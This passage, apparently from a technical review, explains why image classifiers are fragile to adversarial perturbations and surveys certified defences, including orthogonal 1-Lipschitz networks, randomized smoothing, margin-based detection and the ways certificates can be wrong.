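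However, the attack maximised the loss of the original network and did not target the middle layers or the detector. Sun and colleagues also chose the layers by their accuracy on adversarial images. An adaptive attack could target those layers directly, so 46.1% is probably far too high an estimate of robust accuracy. The results do show that tighter clusters weren't responsible for the gain, since a ResNet-20 with strong collapse in its later layers reached 44.2%, slightly less than the ResNet-18, which had no pronounced clustering.

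### A wide gap with a short route across it

As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear score, many small changes to an input can add up, even when a network separates the classes perfectly.

Suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers, and there are two classes, A and B. Each class consists of the same number of clusters, much as "dog" covers several breeds. Each cluster has its own coordinate, where its centre has the value 10, and its centre is 0 everywhere else. All the inputs in a cluster lie exactly on its centre.

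One classifier adds up the coordinates of the A clusters and subtracts those of the B clusters. Every input of class A scores 10 and every input of class B scores −10, so the spread within each class is zero and the gap between the classes is 20, however many clusters there are. But with *k* clusters, the score has a slope of √*k*, so each input is only 10/√*k* from the boundary.

| Clusters in total | Gap between the scores | Slope of the score | Distance to the boundary |
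|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 16 | 20 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

With 100 clusters, an attacker can change every coordinate by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1, so together they reduce it from 10 to 0. The perturbation has an l2 size of only 1, while the nearest input of the other class is 14.1 away.

Another network gives the same scores on all these inputs and is much more robust. It has one unit per cluster, which computes ReLU(2*x* − 10) from that cluster's coordinate *x*. The unit outputs 10 at the cluster's centre and 0 whenever *x* is 5 or less, so small changes to the other coordinates have no effect, even when there are many of them. To change the class, an attacker has to lower one coordinate from 10 to 5 and raise another from 0 to just above 5, which moves the input a distance of 7.07.

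### Why gradient descent can choose the fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can favour fragile solutions. They study two-layer ReLU networks with a single output *N*(*x*), whose sign gives the class, and labels *y* of 1 or −1. They assume training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss.

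Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) had already described where such training leads. Once the loss is low enough that the network classifies every example correctly, the direction of its weights converges to a solution of the first-order optimality conditions for this problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that } y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

Here θ contains all the weights and biases. Training therefore tends towards small weights that still give every example an output margin of at least 1. This also maximises the input margin for a linear classifier, but it may not for a ReLU network.

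Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with *d* inputs in *d* dimensions, each with the value √*d* on its own axis. With *d* = 3,072, each input has a length of about 55. A robust network has one unit per input, with a bias of −1 that keeps the unit's output at zero for all other inputs, and no perturbation smaller than 27.7 changes its prediction. A fragile network has first-layer weights half as large and no biases. Both networks output exactly 1 or −1 for every input, but a perturbation of size 2.83 flips the fragile network's output from 1 to −1. The squared weights and biases add up to 6,148 in the robust network and 3,073 in the fragile one, so the fragile network is the better solution to the optimisation problem.

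The general theorem makes three assumptions about the data:

- All *m* training inputs have length √*d*.
- The inputs are nearly perpendicular. If *p* is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, *m* can be at most (*d* + 1)/(3(*p* + 1)).
- Each label makes up at least a share *c* of the examples.

Under these assumptions, some two-layer network classifies every training input correctly and withstands perturbations of size proportional to √*d*, the largest order possible. But gradient flow leads to a network that a perturbation of order

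$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2 m}}$$

can fool on every training input. The attacker adds the perturbation to inputs of one class and subtracts it from inputs of the other. Its direction is the sum of all training inputs multiplied by their labels, so it depends only on the data and works on every network that the training could produce, whatever its width.

The proof also shows that, with suitably scaled weights, these provably fragile networks output exactly 1 or −1 on every training input. Their output clusters therefore have no spread.

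In experiments on random data with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, the same perturbation direction changed the label of every example close to the minimum output margin, even with far more training examples than the theorem allows. These examples made up at least 92% of the training set in each experiment. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly affected the perturbation size needed.

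The theorem covers only training inputs, and it excludes clusters of similar inputs unless few of them attain the minimum margin. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits. Its data come from *k* Gaussian clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres have length √*d* and are nearly perpendicular, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most 1. The training set must contain at least *k* ln² *d* examples, enough to include every cluster with high probability.

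They prove that gradient flow then reaches a network that classifies new inputs accurately but is fragile if there are many clusters. A single perturbation of order √(*d*/(*c*²*k*)), added or subtracted according to the class, fools the network on almost all new inputs. Yet a two-layer network with one unit per cluster would be just as accurate and withstand perturbations of size √*d*/8. If *d* = 10,000 and there are about 100 clusters, the perturbation that fools the first network has size roughly 10 and the one the second withstands roughly 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

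Frei and colleagues' explanation matches the averaging example. Near a given input, the robust network responds to changes in only one cluster's direction, while the trained network responds to changes in all *k* cluster directions. They point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training input, would be robust on very tight clusters. The fragility therefore comes from the training rather than the data.

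In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) traced this behaviour to individual hidden units. They proved that gradient descent makes each unit's weights an average of several cluster centres, even when separate features in the data could identify each cluster. An attacker can then move the input against the averaged direction. They also found this averaging in experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

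It is unclear how much of this applies to deep image classifiers. The theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues require two layers, two classes, nearly perpendicular data and training that continues towards its limit. Photographs of cats and dogs are not nearly perpendicular. Still, the theorems prove that well-separated data, accurate predictions and a uniform output margin do not together guarantee robustness.

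### Feature compression

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation. They argue that a network bases its decision on only a small part of what distinguishes two classes, so an attacker has to change only that part.

In their simplest theorem, each of *d* random inputs in *d* dimensions has its own class. The network gives every input a logit of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others, so the outputs are again perfectly arranged. With *d* = 3,072, the inputs are about 78 apart, so a classifier that picks the class of the closest known input withstands perturbations of up to about 39. The network withstands perturbations only up to a constant size, regardless of *d*.

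The reason is easiest to see in a linear network. The weight vector for a class must be perpendicular to the 3,071 other inputs to give them all a logit of 0, which leaves only one possible direction. An input of length 55 typically has a component of only about 1 in that direction, and removing that component is enough to reduce the logit to 0.

Gao and colleagues measure compression by the angle θ between the gradient of the predicted class's lead over a rival and the straight line to the nearest input of the rival class. If the gradient has about the same size everywhere, an attack along the gradient has to travel only cos θ times as far as one along the line. In the averaging example with 100 clusters, cos θ is 0.141, which reduces the ideal distance of 7.07 to the actual distance of 1.

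One of the small trained networks used to test the idea was nonlinear and had 17-dimensional inputs. For one group of inputs, an attack on it needed a perturbation of 0.80, while the ideal boundary was 5.19 away. The ratio of these distances was 0.155, close to the cosine of 0.153. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because geometry alone makes the ratio equal the cosine when the score is nearly linear and its boundary is halfway between the two inputs.

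A more demanding test was to predict the cosine from the data alone. Of 20 linear networks with 12-dimensional inputs that classified all training data correctly, 18 had weights pointing roughly in the direction the theory assumes. For those 18, the predicted cosine averaged 0.328 and the measured cosine averaged 0.365.

Gao and colleagues present their theory as more general than that of Vardi and colleagues because it covers exponentially many inputs and does not need them to be nearly perpendicular. But their main proofs concern linear networks that fit prescribed outputs exactly, and their argument for nonlinear networks assumes that gradients change little in size. Their title's claim that compression is "the root cause" goes beyond this evidence.

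### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of this fragility in how networks store features. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that a network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can store many more features in slightly overlapping directions if most features are absent from most inputs. This is called superposition.

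On ordinary inputs, few features are active, so overlaps between features do little harm. But an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. If 80 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, activating one of them by 0.1 shifts the target by only 0.005, but activating all 80 by 0.1 shifts it by 0.4. The attacker can repeat this at every layer. Measurements of collapse in the last layer would not reveal overlaps in earlier layers.

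Gorton and Lewis extended a 2022 experiment by Elhage and colleagues, in which a small network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Making the features rarer increases superposition, so Gorton and Lewis could control it and measure its effect on robustness. They trained 30 networks and attacked them with perturbations 10% as large as the average input. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip when features shared a dimension in opposite pairs.

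Adversarial training reduced superposition. But the resulting networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition can't be the only factor. These small networks also reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them.

For real classifiers, the evidence is indirect, because nobody can yet set or directly measure the superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few features at a time, on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet18 networks. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately, which suggests that those networks' features overlap less. In the last group of layers, PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images, while FGSM images activated only 1.02 times as many. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge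 that their results are compatible with causes of adversarial examples other than superposition.

The three explanations (averaging, compression and superposition) overlap more than the papers proposing them suggest. Averaging and compression both leave the gradient pointing away from the direction that truly separates the classes, and superposition is one way for many small changes to add up. Averaging has the most rigorous support, but only in a narrow setting. Experiments on superposition have changed the proposed cause and observed the effect, though so far only in toy networks. None of these studies tests all three explanations on the same classifier, so there is little basis for ranking them.

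### Recovering robustness on the same data

If training causes the fragility, training differently should remove it without changing the inputs. Li, Pan and colleagues found that more detailed labels can improve robustness. In the averaging example, suppose the network has to name the cluster instead of just the class. The sum of all the A coordinates can't distinguish the A clusters, since it is 10 for each of them. A linear classifier can use each cluster's own coordinate as its logit, which gives an output margin of 10 and a boundary 7.07 away. Predicting A whenever the cluster with the largest logit belongs to A keeps that distance.

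Such labels are available only if someone knows what the clusters are. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) describes a method that keeps the original labels and replaces ReLU with a polynomial version of it. Training then tends to align each unit with the centre of one subclass. The resulting classifier is accurate and withstands attacks of a constant size, in a setting where training with ordinary ReLU produces a fragile one. In experiments on real datasets, shallow networks with the new activation were also much more robust than ReLU networks.

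A simplified example with squares shows why a higher power helps. Suppose we replace each coordinate in the averaging score with ReLU(*x*)²/10. The scores on the original inputs are still 10 and −10. With 100 clusters, changing every coordinate by 0.1 lowered the old score from 10 to 0, but it lowers the new score only to about 9.75, because squaring makes small values much smaller. The boundary is again 7.07 away.

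Adversarial training can improve robustness without finer labels or a new activation. In Su and colleagues' experiments, it raised the same architectures' accuracy on perturbed training images from 0% to 100%. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced both vulnerability and the number of features stored per dimension. The arrangement of overlaps between features stayed very similar, so the networks did not reorganise their features from scratch.

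## Networks whose Lipschitz constant is enforced

Adversarial training and finer labels can make a network less sensitive to small changes, but neither gives a guaranteed bound on the sensitivity that remains. Some designs fix the Lipschitz constant before training. Training then cannot widen the gap between classes in the output by making the network steeper, so a wider gap means a larger certified radius.

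The constant is usually set to 1. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a network built from 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz at any depth. A logit margin of *m* in such a network certifies an l2 radius of *m*/√2. For AlexNet, the product of the layers' constants came to about 793,000.

### Layers that preserve distances

Dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives it a constant of 1, but this is little use by itself because it shrinks the margins by the same factor. Useful layers must not stretch distances, and they should not shrink them much either. If each of 50 layers shrank distances by 10%, only about 0.5% of the original distance would remain.

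A square matrix *W* is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$, where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by *W* rotates or reflects it without changing its length, and Luo and colleagues prove that this map has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Because *W* stretches all directions equally, multiplying the constants of several such layers doesn't overestimate the Lipschitz constant of the layers combined.

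The activation functions between the layers matter too. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it erases the distance between −1 and −3 by turning both into 0. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which groups the numbers into pairs and sorts each pair in descending order, without changing the pair's length as a vector. For example, (−1, 3) becomes (3, −1).

### Three ways to get orthogonal weights

**A penalty.** Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a term to the loss that grows as a weight matrix moves away from orthogonality:

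$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Brau and colleagues show what one gradient step on this term does if β and the learning rate are both 1/2. Each singular value *s* of the matrix, which is the factor by which it stretches one particular direction, becomes *s*(3 − *s*²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. Repeating the step would make the matrix orthogonal, but doing so after every weight update costs too much. In practice training takes only a few such steps, so the matrix stays merely close to orthogonal. Small excesses compound: if 50 layers each stretch distances by up to 5%, the product of their constants is about 11.

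**Parameterisation.** Here training adjusts an unconstrained matrix *V*, and a formula converts it into an orthogonal one. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

If *V* is the single column (1, 2), then $V^\top V$ = 5 and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

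Both columns have length 1 and are perpendicular. Any other nonzero column would also give an orthogonal matrix, so ordinary gradient descent can change *V* freely. *V* needs fewer columns than rows, because a square *V* of full rank always gives −*I*.

For convolutional layers, Lai and colleagues apply a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and then use the same formula at every frequency. Two older methods, SOC and LOT, approximate an orthogonal convolution iteratively, and the approximation can fail. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's matrices lost their orthogonality with some starting weights. Their formula needs no such approximation, but *W* is always symmetric, so a single layer can't perform an arbitrary rotation.

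**Optimisation on the orthogonal matrices.** Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, train orthogonal matrices directly. An ordinary gradient step would spoil them. Suppose *W* is the 2-by-2 identity matrix and a step adds 0.1 in one corner and −0.1 in the opposite one. The columns then have length 1.005, and after 100 such steps they would have length 1.64. LipNeXt's optimiser turns the matrix instead:

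1. It removes the part of the gradient that would take the matrix away from orthogonality.
2. It converts the rest into a skew-symmetric matrix *A*, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal.
3. It multiplies *W* by the matrix exponential exp(*A*) = *I* + *A* + *A*²/2 + …, which is orthogonal for every skew-symmetric *A*.

In the example, this rotates the matrix by 0.1 radians and leaves the columns at length 1.

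Computing the full exponential takes a lot of computation, but large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of its power series are usually enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, stopping at *A*²/2 makes the columns too long by about one part in ten million. These errors add up, so the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

This method works for matrices but not for convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting a quarter of its channels one pixel up, down, left or right. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

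### Training for a larger margin

If a 1-Lipschitz network has tiny margins, its certificates are valid but cover radii too small to be useful. A prediction can be certified at radius ε only if the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than √2 ε. For a radius of 36/255 (about 0.141), a common choice for these networks, the margin must exceed about 0.20.

The hinge loss is √2 ε minus the margin if the margin is below √2 ε, and zero otherwise. When √2 ε is 0.2, an image with a margin of 0.05 has a loss of 0.15, and an image with a margin of 0.3 has a loss of zero.

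A smoother alternative modifies cross-entropy by subtracting an offset, typically √2 ε, from the correct class's logit, then dividing all logits by a temperature *t* before softmax. As in Lipschitz-margin training, the loss is small only when the correct logit exceeds the others by more than the offset. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin upwards for two classes, where 1 is the maximum.

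| Margin | Ordinary cross-entropy | Offset 0.2, *t* = 1 | Offset 0.2, *t* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.002 |

Training at a low temperature concentrates on images that fall short of the target, while training at a high temperature also keeps pushing images that have already passed it. This fits Brau and colleagues' description of higher temperatures improving certified accuracy at large radii but lowering accuracy on unaltered images.

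GloRo, a method from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's logit plus √2 *L*ε, where ε is the radius to certify. Suppose *L* = 1 and the logits are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. For a radius of 36/255, the extra class scores 0.70, which is below the top logit, so the prediction is certified. For a radius of 108/255, it scores 1.10, which is above the top logit, so the prediction is not certified. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the extra one, so the network is trained for classification and certification together.

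Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network can't give every image a large margin, so it should not spend effort on images that already have one. Their logit annealing loss is

$$-T\,(1-p_y)^{\beta}\,\log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the correct class's probability after subtracting an offset of 2 from its logit and dividing by the temperature *T* = 0.75. The factor with β = 5 fades the loss out. An image with a probability of 0.1 keeps 59% of its loss, while one with a probability of 0.5 keeps only 3%.

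A theorem based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of networks can fit random labels, supports the argument. For a network with constant *L* and a target margin of τ, the upper bound on this quantity is *L*/τ times the average length of the inputs. For real images the bound is too loose to prove anything. A mid-grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has length 27.7, so with *L* = τ = 1 the bound is about 28, although the quantity can't exceed 1. The same argument can be supported more simply by the fact that two images of different classes that are *d* apart can't both have a certified radius above *d*/2.

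The logit annealing loss has a modest measured effect. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy and 0.284 with logit annealing. On ImageNet, adding the loss to Lai and colleagues' network raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.5% to 19.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered it from 43.0% to 42.5%.

### Certified accuracy on three datasets

The table compares BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from their layers, with LipNeXt. All figures are percentages of test images, and all radii are measured in the l2 norm. "Generated" means that training also used images generated by a diffusion model.

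| Dataset | Network | Generated | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
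| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported | not reported |

No later deterministic method seems to have beaten LipNeXt's best figures. Part of its lead comes from size, since the LipNeXt networks in the table have 256 million to 2 billion parameters and BRONet has at most 86 million. The design also helps, because a LipNeXt of about BRONet's size still beat BRONet on CIFAR-10 at every radius, with 71.2%, 59.2% and 45.9%.

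For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues also trained a separate network for a radius of 1. It classified 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and had 22.4% certified accuracy. An earlier Lipschitz network, LiResNet, had reached 18.8% and 14.2%. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at this radius rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the network's width quadrupled. Adding layers beyond 64 brought no further gain.

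These percentages confirm the cluster argument when its premise holds. In a 1-Lipschitz network, every correctly classified image whose logit margin exceeds 0.20 keeps its label under any l2 perturbation of up to 36/255, so robustness at this radius can be measured without running an attack.

Brau and colleagues put the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, which was trained with 300 million generated images, at about 74% accuracy under attack. This figure isn't directly comparable with LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7%, which covers l2 changes of up to 36/255. The 74% is for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, which can have an l2 size of 1.74, about 12 times as large. A stronger attack could also lower the 74%, whereas certified accuracy is a minimum that no attack within the certified radius can reduce.

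### Prototypes with a Lipschitz penalty

BRONet and LipNeXt choose the class with the highest logit. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, by Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, is a closer test of the original argument because it combines compact classes, a nearest-centre rule and a limit on the Lipschitz constant.

Their network converts an image into features and compares them with one prototype per class. If $d^+$ is the distance to the correct prototype and $d^-$ the distance to the nearest wrong one, the features can move by $(d^- - d^+)/2$ before the class changes. Dividing by the feature map's Lipschitz constant would give a certified radius in pixel space.

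To limit that constant, they add random noise to each training image and penalise the network if the features move more than 0.032 times as far as the pixels. At the same time, they train a linear layer to classify the images. They then freeze the feature layers and fit two other classifiers to the same features, a support vector machine (a linear boundary chosen to maximise the margin) and the prototypes. They repeat all of this without the penalty, which gives six models per dataset.

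The table shows results for the prototype models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The perturbation sizes are the average l2 changes that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed. The last column gives the share of noisy training pairs that still broke the limit of 0.032.

| Dataset | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Perturbation without penalty | Perturbation with penalty | Pairs over the limit |
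|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 | 95% |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 | 55% |

On MNIST, combining the prototype model with the penalty improved robustness. Under PGD with an l-infinity limit of 0.2, this model kept 52.9% accuracy, while all three models without the penalty fell to nearly zero. Under FGSM it kept about 81% at the same limit and 43% at 0.4. The penalty also helped the linear model, raising the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation from 0.91 to 1.79.

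On CIFAR-10, the same combination was the most robust of the six under FGSM and PGD, but the penalty showed no benefit under the Carlini-Wagner attack. On Imagenette, the prototypes with the penalty did best under FGSM at larger limits, but the support vector machine with the penalty did best under PGD. The paper is inconsistent about whether the penalty helped the linear model and the support vector machine on these two datasets.

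The last column shows a likely reason for the difference. On CIFAR-10, almost every pair broke the limit, and the average stretch was 0.081, about 2.5 times the target, so that experiment didn't test the argument under the condition it assumes. A penalty ten times as strong reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 67.0% on CIFAR-10 and 30.7% on Imagenette, and 40% of the CIFAR-10 pairs still broke the limit.

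Even a penalty of zero would not have certified robustness, because the penalty was measured with random noise, which rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. A network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its features, which brings the prototypes closer together and leaves the radius unchanged. Shrinking alone can't explain the MNIST result, because it would not have made the attacks harder.

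Even without any penalty, the prototype classifier resisted FGSM better than the other two classifiers on all three datasets. Khan and colleagues used only one random start for PGD and did not run AutoAttack. They also report that in an early trial they mistakenly set the attack to increase the Lipschitz penalty along with the classification loss, which made the network look much more robust than it was.

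### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains the same kind of bound without constraining the network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies assigned to each class can't change much.

Brau and colleagues explain how this amounts to a Lipschitz bound. Let σ be the noise's standard deviation, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of the vote for the top two classes. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to a class's share gives a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the original network looks like. The difference between two such scores has a constant of at most 2/σ, so the certified radius is

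$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2/\sigma}$$

This is again a margin divided by a constant. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the margin is 2.56, the constant is 4 and the radius is 0.64. Shares of 0.99 and 0.01 give a radius of 1.16.

The method estimates the shares from a finite sample because they cannot be computed exactly. If all of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same class, one can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of about 1.6 for σ = 0.5. A larger radius needs more samples or more noise, and the network has to classify the noisy images correctly.

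Hu and colleagues name two drawbacks of randomized smoothing. The certificate can be wrong, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%, and each image takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network, compared with a single run for a 1-Lipschitz network. Most studies of randomized smoothing have therefore certified no more than 1,000 test images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces part of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. This made certification almost ten times as fast on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and raised certified accuracy.

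### Rejecting inputs with small margins

A known Lipschitz constant *L* can also help detect attacks. Suppose a perturbation of size at most ε changes the predicted class of a correctly classified image. Before the attack, the new class had a lower logit than the old one, and the perturbation can raise the new logit relative to the old by at most √2 *L*ε. The attacked image therefore has a logit margin of at most √2 *L*ε, so a system that rejects every input with a margin this small will catch every successful attack of size at most ε.

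Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build detectors on this principle in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. On CIFAR-10, they use SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, and certify the detection of all successful attacks within the limit.

The detector uses the same threshold as certification, so it also raises false alarms, rejecting every unaltered image that lacks a certificate. LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 81.7% at 36/255, so such a detector would reject about 12% of the images that the network gets right.

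For ordinary networks without a useful global Lipschitz constant, Zhang and colleagues estimate a local constant. On a CIFAR-10 VGG16, the detectors rejected every successful attack in their tests, but the estimate was large enough to prove the rejection for only 62% to 82% of those attacks. At an l2 limit of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the network reduced that rate to 32.2%, and the detector still rejected at least 99% of attacks.

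### Lost accuracy and the problem with attention

An ordinary ResNet-18 can classify about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt trained without generated images. Accuracy falls further when the network is trained for a larger radius. On unaltered ImageNet images, LipNeXt's accuracy was 57.0% when Hu and colleagues trained it for a radius of 36/255, and 41.0% when they trained it for a radius of 1. AOL, a method from 2022, shows the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. Trained without generated images, it certified 49.0% of images at a radius of 108/255, more than either network in the table, but classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly.

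The constant of 1 can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, since dividing the logits by a constant never changes a prediction. The accuracy is lost in exchange for a larger margin. Constraining each layer may lower accuracy further by excluding some functions that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks with sorting activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. But the proof uses the l-infinity norm to measure distances, and the case of several outputs remains open.

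Attention, the central operation of transformers, doesn't fit this framework because its slope has no upper limit. It compares parts of the input by multiplying them with one another, so doubling the input quadruples the scores, and the slope grows with the size of the input, as the slope of *x*² does. Pixel values are bounded, which keeps the Lipschitz constant finite in practice, but it can be very large.

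Some researchers replace the dot product in attention with a squared distance or a cosine similarity. The Lipschitz bound for the squared distance gets worse as the input sequence gets longer. According to Brau and colleagues, no one has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt adapts its overall layout from LiResNet and uses shifts instead of attention.

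### When the certificate is wrong

An underestimate of the Lipschitz constant inflates the certified radius. The power method, the most common way to compute a layer's constant, produces underestimates. It multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, repeating until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretch. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two coordinates and leaves the second unchanged, so its constant is 2. Starting from the vector (0.1, 1), the estimates are 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98. Stopping after the second estimate would make the radius about 1.7 times too large. Errors in several layers multiply.

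Gram iteration approaches the constant from above by working with the whole matrix. In the same example, its estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping early therefore only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

This kind of error can undermine a whole set of certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray, whose verified certifier uses Gram iteration, found several flaws in GloRo's reference implementation. Brau and colleagues describe one demonstration in which a model was certified as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share of the images.

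Even when the Lipschitz constant is correct, rounding errors that occur when the network runs can make a certificate false. Murray tested this on three small networks. With ordinary training and 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii below about 0.000002, and a search at the usual radii found none.

An attacker who can alter the weights can cause the certifier to issue false certificates. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes practically cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the layer's output. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images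 at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network assigned to another class. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

Murray's certifier adds a separate bound on the rounding error and rejected all of these false certificates. On networks with ordinary weights, it rejected few valid ones except on CIFAR-10.

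Lower precision makes the problem worse. When the three ordinary networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger than with 32 bits. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds even more coarsely. If the network also runs in that format, its certificates need an allowance for rounding.

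## How the attack and the dataset limit the argument

Certificates like LipNeXt's cover changes only up to a stated l2 size, usually 36/255 (about 0.141). Whether an attack stays within that limit depends on how it spreads its changes over the image.

### What an l2 radius covers

If a change is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 radius of 36/255 lets each number change by only about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step. The usual l-infinity limit is 8/255.

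The table gives the sizes of several changes to a 32-by-32 colour image. Only the first is within the radius.

| Change | l2 size | l-infinity size |
|---|---|---|
| One brightness step in 1,000 of the 3,072 numbers | 0.12 | 1/255 |
| One brightness step in every number | 0.22 | 1/255 |
| Two steps more red in every pixel | 0.25 | 2/255 |
| One black pixel turned white | 1.73 | 1 |
| Eight steps in every number | 1.74 | 8/255 |
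| A white patch of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background | 6.9 | 1 |

An l-infinity certificate doesn't cover every attack. A certificate for 8/255 covers every l2 change of up to 8/255, because no single input value can change by more than the l2 size of the whole change. But it doesn't cover all l2 changes of up to 36/255, because an attacker could put the entire change into one value. It also doesn't cover the white pixel or the patch, which can change a few values by much more than 8/255.

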